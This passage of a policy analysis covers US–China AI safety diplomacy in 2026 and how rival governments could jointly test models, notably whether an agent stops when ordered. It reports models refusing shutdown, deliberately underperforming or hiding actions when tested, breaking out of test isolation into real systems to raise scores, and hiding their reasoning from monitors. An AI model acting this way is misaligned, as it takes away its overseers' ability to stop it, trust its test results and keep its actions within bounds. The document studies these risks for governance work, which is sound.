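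| Model | Overall score | Tasks in which it gained full control of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, unnamed | 76.2 percent on average | 20 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2 percent | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2, another Chinese model | 24.4 percent | Not given |

Kimi K3 took full control of a system in none of the 41 tasks, but that does not prove it never can. A model that could do so in 7 percent of such tasks would still fail all 41 about 5 percent of the time. The gap between zero and 20, however, is too large for luck to explain.

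The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". Shen, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, presented the finding as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open-weight models. Two weeks later Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that Kimi K3's lack of safeguards made it "a very good hacking model".

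Both assessments can be right. The institutes measured how difficult an attack the model could write, while Singer was concerned with what would stop it from attacking. A moderately skilled model that anyone can download and that refuses no requests may help more criminals than a better one that its developer supervises. Hackers can also retrain an open-weight model, so they might make Kimi K3 more capable than it was in testing.

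American officials seemed no calmer about Chinese models after the assessment. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including Moonshot, of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was talking about how people used the models, not how skilled the models were, so the assessment does not contradict him. These reactions do suggest that the alarm in Washington depended on more than how well Chinese models could hack.

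For a Chinese official, this was better evidence than CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek the year before. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights and ExploitBench is public, so Chinese engineers could check the score of 32.2 percent themselves, though not the 76.2 percent, because the institutes did not name the American models.

### Three versions of one warning

On 14 September 2026, TC260 published the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. China's internet regulator guided the work, and the drafters included two research bodies close to the regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The three editions, published a year apart, show how the same committee wrote about loss of control as AI changed. The Straits Times describes the wording of the first two, and the third column comes from TC260.

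| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the danger arises | In future; the drafters cannot rule it out | In future, perhaps after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Some warning signs have already appeared; escape from human control remains possible |
| What AI might do | Obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control | Obtain resources, copy itself and seek power | Take resources and access without permission, deceive evaluators, hide its abilities and refuse instructions |
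| Guiding principle | None on loss of control | Trustworthy application and preventing loss of control | The same principle, now naming the behaviour of AI agents as a prominent risk |

The 2024 edition described self-awareness in AI, an idea from science fiction, and classed it as an ethical risk. The 2026 edition describes deception, which an engineer could look for in a log file. It lists deception among the ordinary defects of models, alongside false answers and unreliable safeguards, and puts escape from human control in a separate category of wider effects on society. Companies can therefore test for deception as a fault before release, which they could hardly have done with self-awareness.

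The preface goes further than the earlier warning about a sudden leap. It says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. It also calls for research on internationally agreed rules for catastrophic risks, but the same passage calls innovation and development the first priority.

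The law scholar Wen Yuheng, in his interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, attributes the change to a jump in models' ability since late 2025, when they began carrying out tasks as well as answering questions. The drafters gave agents their own list of risks and a long appendix on managing them. They did the same, more briefly, for robots and other AI-controlled machines, because these machines' mistakes can injure people.

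Some of the new wording came from Xi Jinping. On 17 July he told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", in the translation quoted by MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). TC260 repeated this list almost word for word in its principle on loss of control. Xi had used part of the list with the Politburo in April 2025, before any of the summer 2026 incidents, so the principle is better evidence of his instructions than of what the drafters had learned from tests.

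### Foreign evidence in a Chinese text

The drafters added two boxes on recent evidence. The first, which TC260 attributes to industry reports, lists three kinds of behaviour. Some models refused to stop when users tried to shut them down. Some noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. Others, trying to improve their test scores, broke out of isolation and entered real systems. The second box, on cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself, cites research and tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed simulated attacks and left their test environments.

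The Chinese text names no company, model or country. But it describes entry into real outside systems, which points strongly to the American incidents. Kimi K3, the Chinese model in the summer's reports, had not tried to enter anyone else's systems. The detail about test scores also matches the cheating that the UN panel described in the OpenAI case. So evidence disclosed by American companies, or by people investigating them, very likely informed a Chinese official text within about two months.

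American and Chinese officials were quarrelling about AI at the time, and a government that distrusts a rival would normally discount the rival's reports. The drafters don't mention any attempt to reproduce the findings, and may have believed them because the companies were reporting their own failures. A company has good reason to exaggerate its model's skill, as critics suspected Anthropic of doing with Mythos, but little reason to invent an embarrassing breach.

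The evidence was also easy for Chinese officials to accept, since it made American developers look careless. A harder test of their willingness to accept evidence would be a box describing a failure by a leading Chinese model and naming its developer. The framework has no such box, but it does apply the lesson to all developers. It is mainly for Chinese companies, and its existing box warns that such behaviour could make it harder for operators to interrupt a system and for testers to trust their results.

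It is less certain how much the incidents changed. In May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, the internet regulator had already issued joint guidelines on AI agents that listed "operational loss of control" as a risk, The Straits Times reports. Under the guidelines, developers were to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and users were to have the final say over agents' decisions. The principle on preventing loss of control dates from 2025. Without the summer's incidents, the third edition would probably have had much the same structure and the same principle, but no example of a model entering real systems.

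It's also unclear how far China can act on the warning. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the internet regulator, says that China urgently needs regular professional testing of models' safeguards and of hidden flaws in open-source components. Li Yangchun, of one of the institutes that worked on the framework, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks. By Wang's account, parts of that system do not exist yet.

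Two other risks in the framework look more like arguments with Washington. The drafters complain that the makers of closed models set the safety rules alone, and that users can't change these rules and often can't see them. They also warn that "individual countries" use export controls to cut others off from chips, software and services. Both complaints serve Chinese interests, because the best closed models are American, and Chinese companies depend on foreign chips. But the first complaint also has technical merit, and in the same paragraph the drafters criticize open models, the kind that Chinese companies are best known for. They admit that people can strip the safeguards from these models and that no developer can repair every copy.

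An American reader who sees a trade complaint alongside the evidence on escaping models may be tempted to dismiss both. A Chinese reader might likewise dismiss CAISI's security findings on DeepSeek because they came with a price comparison.

### Mixed signals from both capitals

The day before TC260 published the new edition, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chen focused on AI as a foreign power's tool, while the standards committee worried mostly about AI tools that ignore their users. This fits the idea that institutions shape what governments see, because a security ministry and a technical committee stressed different risks from the same generation of models. The two views do overlap, since the framework also covers hackers who use AI.

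Chinese state media were hostile to the idea of slowing down. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower development for the sake of safety but also said, Lim and Kok report, that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger". The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic. That remark about China makes the reaction easier to understand, because a pause that preserved the current order would leave the United States ahead. Chinese officials could believe that AI might escape human control and still reject a remedy proposed on those terms. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up.

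Hugging Face's experience gave Beijing a practical argument for open models. Its staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate the July intrusion because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful. Defenders sometimes have to ask a model about attacks, and strict safeguards may block those questions.

Trump's signals were inconsistent too. He repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and he too invoked the race with China. Yet in September, after reports of models escaping their makers' control, he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He also created a "Super Intelligence Force" and ordered a report on AI risks from his science advisers, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His administration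 hasn't said how it will check whether companies comply with the pact.

The response was much milder than the one in June, when Trump ordered agencies to test models for hacking ability. A model that can break into a bank raises familiar fears of criminals and foreign spies, whom several agencies are already responsible for stopping. No American agency has a comparable duty to deal with a model that disobeys its developer. This may partly explain the difference, although Trump's distaste for regulation would be enough on its own.

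European governments had less to revise because the EU's code of practice and Britain's research programme already covered loss of control. For both, the summer's events were mostly examples of that danger.

### Who directs the American testers?

A test's value to other governments depends on whether the testers can publish their findings. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the American centre that assessed Kimi K3 had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The administration also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI.

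The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried in November, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an earlier report by The Information of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The same report says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre about six months earlier.

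Critics fear that political appointees could tone down or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more money and attention, which it needs. Both may be right, because a centre near the president could have more influence on American policy but less credibility abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem in 1955, when many critics read its report on fallout as a defence of the tests it was running. The public evidence on the new arrangement is thin, since most of it comes from anonymous officials, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a result. But a foreign government can't easily tell whether a report has been altered, and it learns nothing from a report that the centre doesn't publish.

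### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Meanwhile, the two governments started talking. What both put in writing is harder to deny than what one side said afterwards, so it helps to keep them separate.

| Meeting | Written by both governments | Reported by one side, or by the press |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | No formal agreement | The leaders discussed an official AI dialogue |
| 20 September, New York | | Bessent says that the dialogue exists, and proposes alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security |
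| 23 to 25 September, Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November; a channel for AI incidents | The White House says that both leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence" |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | | Xi calls for coordination on AI safety; Bessent reports an agreement on military AI |

Accounts of the May talks between Trump and Xi differ slightly. Caixin Global, summarising a commentary, describes an agreement to resume AI dialogue, whereas Lim and Kok say the two sides discussed the idea but did not formalise it. The simplest reading is that Trump and Xi agreed in conversation and left the details to others. Settling the details took four months. In that time the summer's incidents occurred and the American agencies accused Chinese firms of copying. China called the accusation "groundless".

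In New York, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and proposed the alert system. Days later, at the Washington summit, both governments accepted a version of it. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) records a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), uses nearly the same words but writes "super intelligence" throughout. It also says that both leaders agreed to the new term, but China's list, published the same weekend, still uses "AI". The two governments reported the vocabulary differently within hours of agreeing on it, which is a reason to be cautious about anything said without a text.

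Neither text defines an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel would need both details to work. Bessent's proposal in New York had limited the alerts to threats to national security, but neither text repeats that limit. An official could not tell from the texts whether the Hugging Face intrusion or the escape of Kimi K3, which harmed nobody outside the test, would have counted as an incident.

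Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel could still be valuable because the two sides can use it without trusting each other, as long as they admit shared weaknesses. He thinks that named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help officials establish facts early in a crisis. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid without being told to, officials in Beijing might reasonably take it for an attack by the US government unless Washington called them.

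Experience with earlier lines of communication is not encouraging. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Another gap, according to Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, is that AI companies are not part of the arrangement. In the summer's incidents, the companies themselves disclosed what their models had done, and a government can't warn a rival about something its own companies haven't told it.

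American officials also wanted to limit the scope of the talks. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing. The September texts commit the two governments to exchange views and set up a channel, but don't mention sharing test results or testing a model together.

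Xi and Trump emphasised different things when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that China and the United States should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xinhua presents the line about human control as Xi's view, not as something Trump accepted.

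The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A small drone that chose and struck a target by itself would break the first commitment but arguably not the second. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military AI, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

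If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the one on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi reached in 2024, because it would also cover conventional forces. But the only source is one official from one side, who was describing the understanding as a major achievement of the president's trip. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

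## What a joint AI evaluation would need for rival governments to accept it

By November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for incidents, but they had not agreed to test anything together. Lonergan points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the arrangements include no way to verify what either side says. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Researchers in both countries have suggested ways to do this since at least 2025.

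### Five proposals

The easiest proposal is to exchange incident reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls his version "selective sharing" in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Officials would start with limited information, some of it already public, and add more later. A 2025 article in China Daily suggested a shared record of failures, followed by joint red-team exercises, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Incident reports show what can go wrong but not how often, so they are better for choosing what to test than for settling how dangerous models are.

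Other experts want the US and China to compare their test methods. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that each government explain its testing protocols and let the other adopt whatever it finds useful, without bargaining. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University goes further in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), suggesting a technical working group to bring the two countries' methods closer together.

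In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026), AI governance researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue for cooperating on open-weight models. Each country's researchers can examine such a model themselves, so the two governments could run parallel tests of it without having to trust each other or build special facilities.

Xiao also wants scientists to meet in third countries, where they could disagree openly without risking their careers or future travel. A shared laboratory in a third country would go further. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it has already hosted Chinese and Western experts. More than 100 people contributed to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), including staff of UK AISI and China's CAICT, but the list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI.

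A standing scientific panel could judge the evidence. The UN already has one, and so does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose experts had full discretion over what they wrote.

| Proposal | What a sceptical government could check for itself | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Little, unless the other side shares its logs | How often such failures happen |
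| Common test methods | Whether the method is sound | How any particular model behaves |
| Parallel tests of an open-weight model | The result | Whether stronger, closed models behave the same way |
| Third-country laboratory | Whatever its own staff see there | Whether the host is neutral |
| Scientific panel | The published studies | Anything secret or not yet measured |

Parallel testing is the most promising of these for rivals, because each government can reproduce the result with its own engineers. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges evaluations to be a harder area for cooperation than shared protocols or ways of verifying claims about AI systems. Joint work could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, help one side more than the other, expose secrets or let someone sabotage shared tools.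 How serious these dangers are depends largely on what the two sides decide to measure.

### Which danger to measure first

Most proposals begin with hacking and biological weapons, because both governments fear that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists both threats among four dangers that recur in official documents around the world. But tests for these threats are also among the hardest to share.

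The test material is itself dangerous. To find out whether a model can help someone grow a virus, testers need realistic questions about what goes wrong in the laboratory, along with the correct answers. Anyone who obtained both would have a guide to the difficult steps. A hacking test built around an unrepaired flaw could give attackers a flaw they can exploit, and a test that imitates a country's power grid could show an enemy where the grid is weak.

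Tests also reveal what a government can do. If officials tell a rival which hacking tasks they consider alarming, the rival can infer what the government's own hackers find difficult. The US government classified its new hacking benchmark partly for this reason, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Testers also use special techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and a rival could use similar techniques to improve its own models. Bucknall and colleagues cite telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and later became part of some commercial products.

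Allies accept some of these drawbacks. The EU's AI Office and two other members of the international network of AI institutes ran the network's joint hacking tests of AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Rivals could use public hacking tests based on known flaws, though developers may have trained their models on the answers.

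Asia Society thinks biological, chemical and nuclear risks might still be the most manageable early subject, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants third parties to get such weapons. That shared interest is a good reason for the two governments to discuss these risks, but they would still need a safe way to exchange test questions. The United States has kept its questions secret while sharing some of the benefits of its testing. Since April 2024, its nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting. They also helped the company build a filter that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are now learning how the filter works. Washington and Beijing might likewise share safeguards while each keeps its tests secret.

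Bucknall and colleagues suggest measuring something less sensitive, such as how often a model produces false or biased content. This would reveal no military secrets, but it could cause a political dispute, for example over the Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI counted when it tested DeepSeek.

A better subject would be whether a model stops when people tell it to. Testers could ask an AI agent to sort files on a simulated office network, order it to stop halfway through and count how often it carries on. A terrorist would learn nothing useful from the tasks. China Daily reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, also proposes exchanges on loss of control, including how to build test environments that models cannot escape. Testing whether models can escape would be more sensitive than testing whether they obey, because a model that breaks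 out demonstrates hacking skill.

Both governments also have a stake in whether an AI system stops when told to. Chinese drafters have named refusal to stop as a warning sign. Trump's June order does not mention it, so American officials might learn something they had not considered from a clear test result.

### Whose model, and whose tasks?

A joint test should include at least one American and one Chinese open-weight model. If the testers examined only Chinese models, officials in Beijing could dismiss the exercise as another advertisement for American products. Each laboratory would download the same files and compare hashes to confirm that they match.

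The allies have already come close to this. UK AISI and CAISI both tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and in July they assessed Kimi K3 together. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to write attacks on software, but that the model might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

Testing open-weight models will not answer every question, because they are three to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks, according to Singapore AISI. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. That may also widen the gap in what governments can check.

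Jointly evaluating closed models would require much more trust. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers argue they cannot assess a system's safety without access to it, and that officials in Washington tend to hear this as a demand for American technology. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the subject out of the talks.

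Singapore AISI describes a possible approach called double-blind testing, in which the evaluators cannot directly see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests they run. Engineers know that secure systems of this kind are possible but have built few of them. For two rival governments, the engineers would also have to show that the system contains no hidden way to steal the model or change the score.

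The two sides could each write half the tasks and let the other object to unfair ones before testing began. They would first need to agree on definitions. American and Chinese experts have already produced a joint glossary of AI terms in national security, which they updated in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. The glossary gives each country's definition without merging them. The test, however, would need a single definition of "stopped", covering, for example, whether an agent may finish saving a file.

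Secret tasks would make it harder for developers to train their models for the test, but neither government would trust tasks that its rival could change afterwards. The task writers could publish a hash of each secret task in advance, as Anthropic did with its reports of unrepaired flaws, and release the task after testing.

Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent. It lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another. The aircraft carry only sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being observed may inspect them before the flight. In a joint AI test, the equivalent would be software that both sides had examined. Because a rival might hide a backdoor in shared tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

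### Who runs the test?

Each government would probably trust its own laboratory most, so each should run the whole test itself, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both took measurements in the Joint Verification Experiment.

Finding two suitable laboratories would be hard. CAISI has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot block a release. Its parent agency, NIST, has also said that the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions of evaluation, which could make Chinese officials doubt its impartiality. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. Asia Society calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap", because in both countries the officials who make policy cannot test the models,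 and the experts who understand them have no policymaking power.

A laboratory in Singapore could repeat the test and help settle disputes. But Singapore belongs to the international network of AI institutes, which does not include China, so Beijing might want its own staff present.

### Two laboratories disagree: an invented example

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each test the same open-weight model on 100 tasks drawn at random from one large pool. The model ignores an order to stop in 32 percent of the American laboratory's tasks and 45 percent of the Chinese laboratory's. All results in this example are invented.

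Before anyone accuses anyone of cheating, the laboratories should check whether chance could explain the gap of 13 points. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one random set of tasks to another, is

√(0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) = 0.068, or 6.8 points.

By the usual 5 percent standard, a gap is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. Here that threshold is 13.4 points, so the 13-point gap falls just short. If the model really behaved the same way in both places, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6 percent of the time.

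That does not prove that the laboratories agree, because the data are compatible with any true difference from roughly zero to 26 points. If each laboratory ran 400 tasks and got the same percentages, the standard error would halve to 3.4 points, and the gap would easily exceed the new significance threshold of 6.7 points.

The laboratories could also learn more from 100 tasks if both used the same ones. Suppose the model ignored the order in both laboratories on 28 tasks, only in the American one on four, and only in the Chinese one on 17. The totals are still 32 and 45, but the laboratories can now compare results task by task, so the gap can't come from one of them having drawn harder tasks. The standard error of the gap falls to about 4.4 points, which makes the 13-point gap statistically significant. The engineers can also investigate the 21 tasks on which the laboratories got different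 results.

Even with a significant gap, they still would not know why the results differ. One laboratory may have worded the order more firmly, or given the agent a tool that restarts interrupted programs. The laboratories may also count failures differently. If a model has a 10 percent chance of ignoring the order each time, a laboratory that runs the task once has a 10 percent chance of recording a failure. One that runs it ten times and records a failure if any run fails has a 65 percent chance. Singapore AISI therefore recommends that testers report the version of the system, its environment, the exact task, how they prompted the model and what they counted as success.

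The most direct check is for the laboratories to exchange set-ups and run 400 tasks again:

| | American set-up | Chinese set-up |
|---|---|---|
| American laboratory | 32 percent | 44 percent |
| Chinese laboratory | 33 percent | 45 percent |

In this case the difference comes from the set-up. Both laboratories reported their measurements correctly, and the governments could discuss which set-up better resembled real use. If the Chinese laboratory had instead got 45 percent with both set-ups, and the American laboratory 32 percent with both, the engineers would have to look for an undocumented difference or a false report.

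### What to publish, and what would change a mind

For harmless tasks, the laboratories could publish everything, including each step the model took. They should agree on the publication date before they know the results. Asia Society notes that in June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while the government carried out Trump's order. An agreed date would make such a pause harder. The laboratories should also leave out prices and politics, which CAISI included in its report on DeepSeek. If some results have to stay secret, the laboratories should at least say which tests those results came from.

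Rival governments would find it hardest to agree on what the results mean. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would lead them to slow development. MacCarthy and Schonander think such red lines should wait until there is more trust.

The governments could begin more modestly by stating what would change their opinion, without promising to act. In the hypothetical test, American officials might say that a failure rate above 10 percent in both laboratories would lead them to name refusal to stop as a present danger in their next official text. Chinese officials might name a result that would lead them to describe it as less urgent. Though not binding, such statements would make it embarrassing to invent a new objection after seeing the results. A rule for handling new data might also have prevented some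 of the 1959 quarrel over the Nevada tests.

The statements must also allow for uncertainty. If a model obeys in all 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, the laboratories would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. A government that says it would be reassured by "no failures" should also say how many runs that requires.

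### Objections to relying on tests

Models may behave differently when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that models are getting better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Testers can make a test look more like ordinary work, but they cannot be sure they have succeeded. Singapore AISI treats the worst behaviour testers find as a lower bound on how badly a model might behave.

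A test of ability also doesn't measure the probability of harm, because a successful attack requires someone who wants to carry it out, can get hold of the model and can defeat the victim's defences. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 completed its attack on a simulated network that nobody was defending. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that it is unclear how much AI increases the real danger from biological weapons, because practical obstacles also make them hard to produce.

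This is a good argument against reading a test score as a forecast, but a test can still settle a disagreement between officials about whether a model can perform one necessary step, leaving them to argue about the others. Uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who don't, come closer to measuring real danger. But they are slower, and for weapons they again raise the problem of sharing dangerous material.

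Some people fear that shared evidence would speed up a race. A government that learns its rival is close behind may spend more and regulate less, and a published score gives developers a target. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge the danger of helping a rival and that companies tend to chase benchmarks, but they add that this tendency could be useful if the benchmark measured safety. If Chinese and American companies competed to build models that stopped when told to, everyone would benefit. But more obedient models are also more attractive to armies and businesses, so better safety could speed up adoption. The risk of speeding up a race is a strong reason to begin by testing obedience rather than hacking, though doing so would not remove that risk.

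The last objection is that governments can demand proof as a way to delay. James Lewis, an American analyst who has negotiated with China, says in China Daily that the two countries lack the data needed for arms-control talks on AI. He may be right, but governments that refuse to gather the data until they have an agreement will get neither. The US Senate created a similar deadlock with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

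Supporters of evidence-based AI policy reply that bad rules are hard to remove. Bengio's team described this as the "evidence dilemma," and Singapore AISI recommends addressing it through openness and early risk assessment.

In a November 2026 article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Duties to test models and report incidents are sensible because they produce the evidence that both camps say they want, and they cost much less than a ban. A duty to test whether a model obeys a stop order would be a reasonable start, and either government could impose it without believing that a catastrophe was likely.

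For stricter measures, the governments could set a date for the joint test and decide in advance which temporary precautions would apply if the results were late. An official who wanted to avoid those precautions would then have a reason to finish the test on time.
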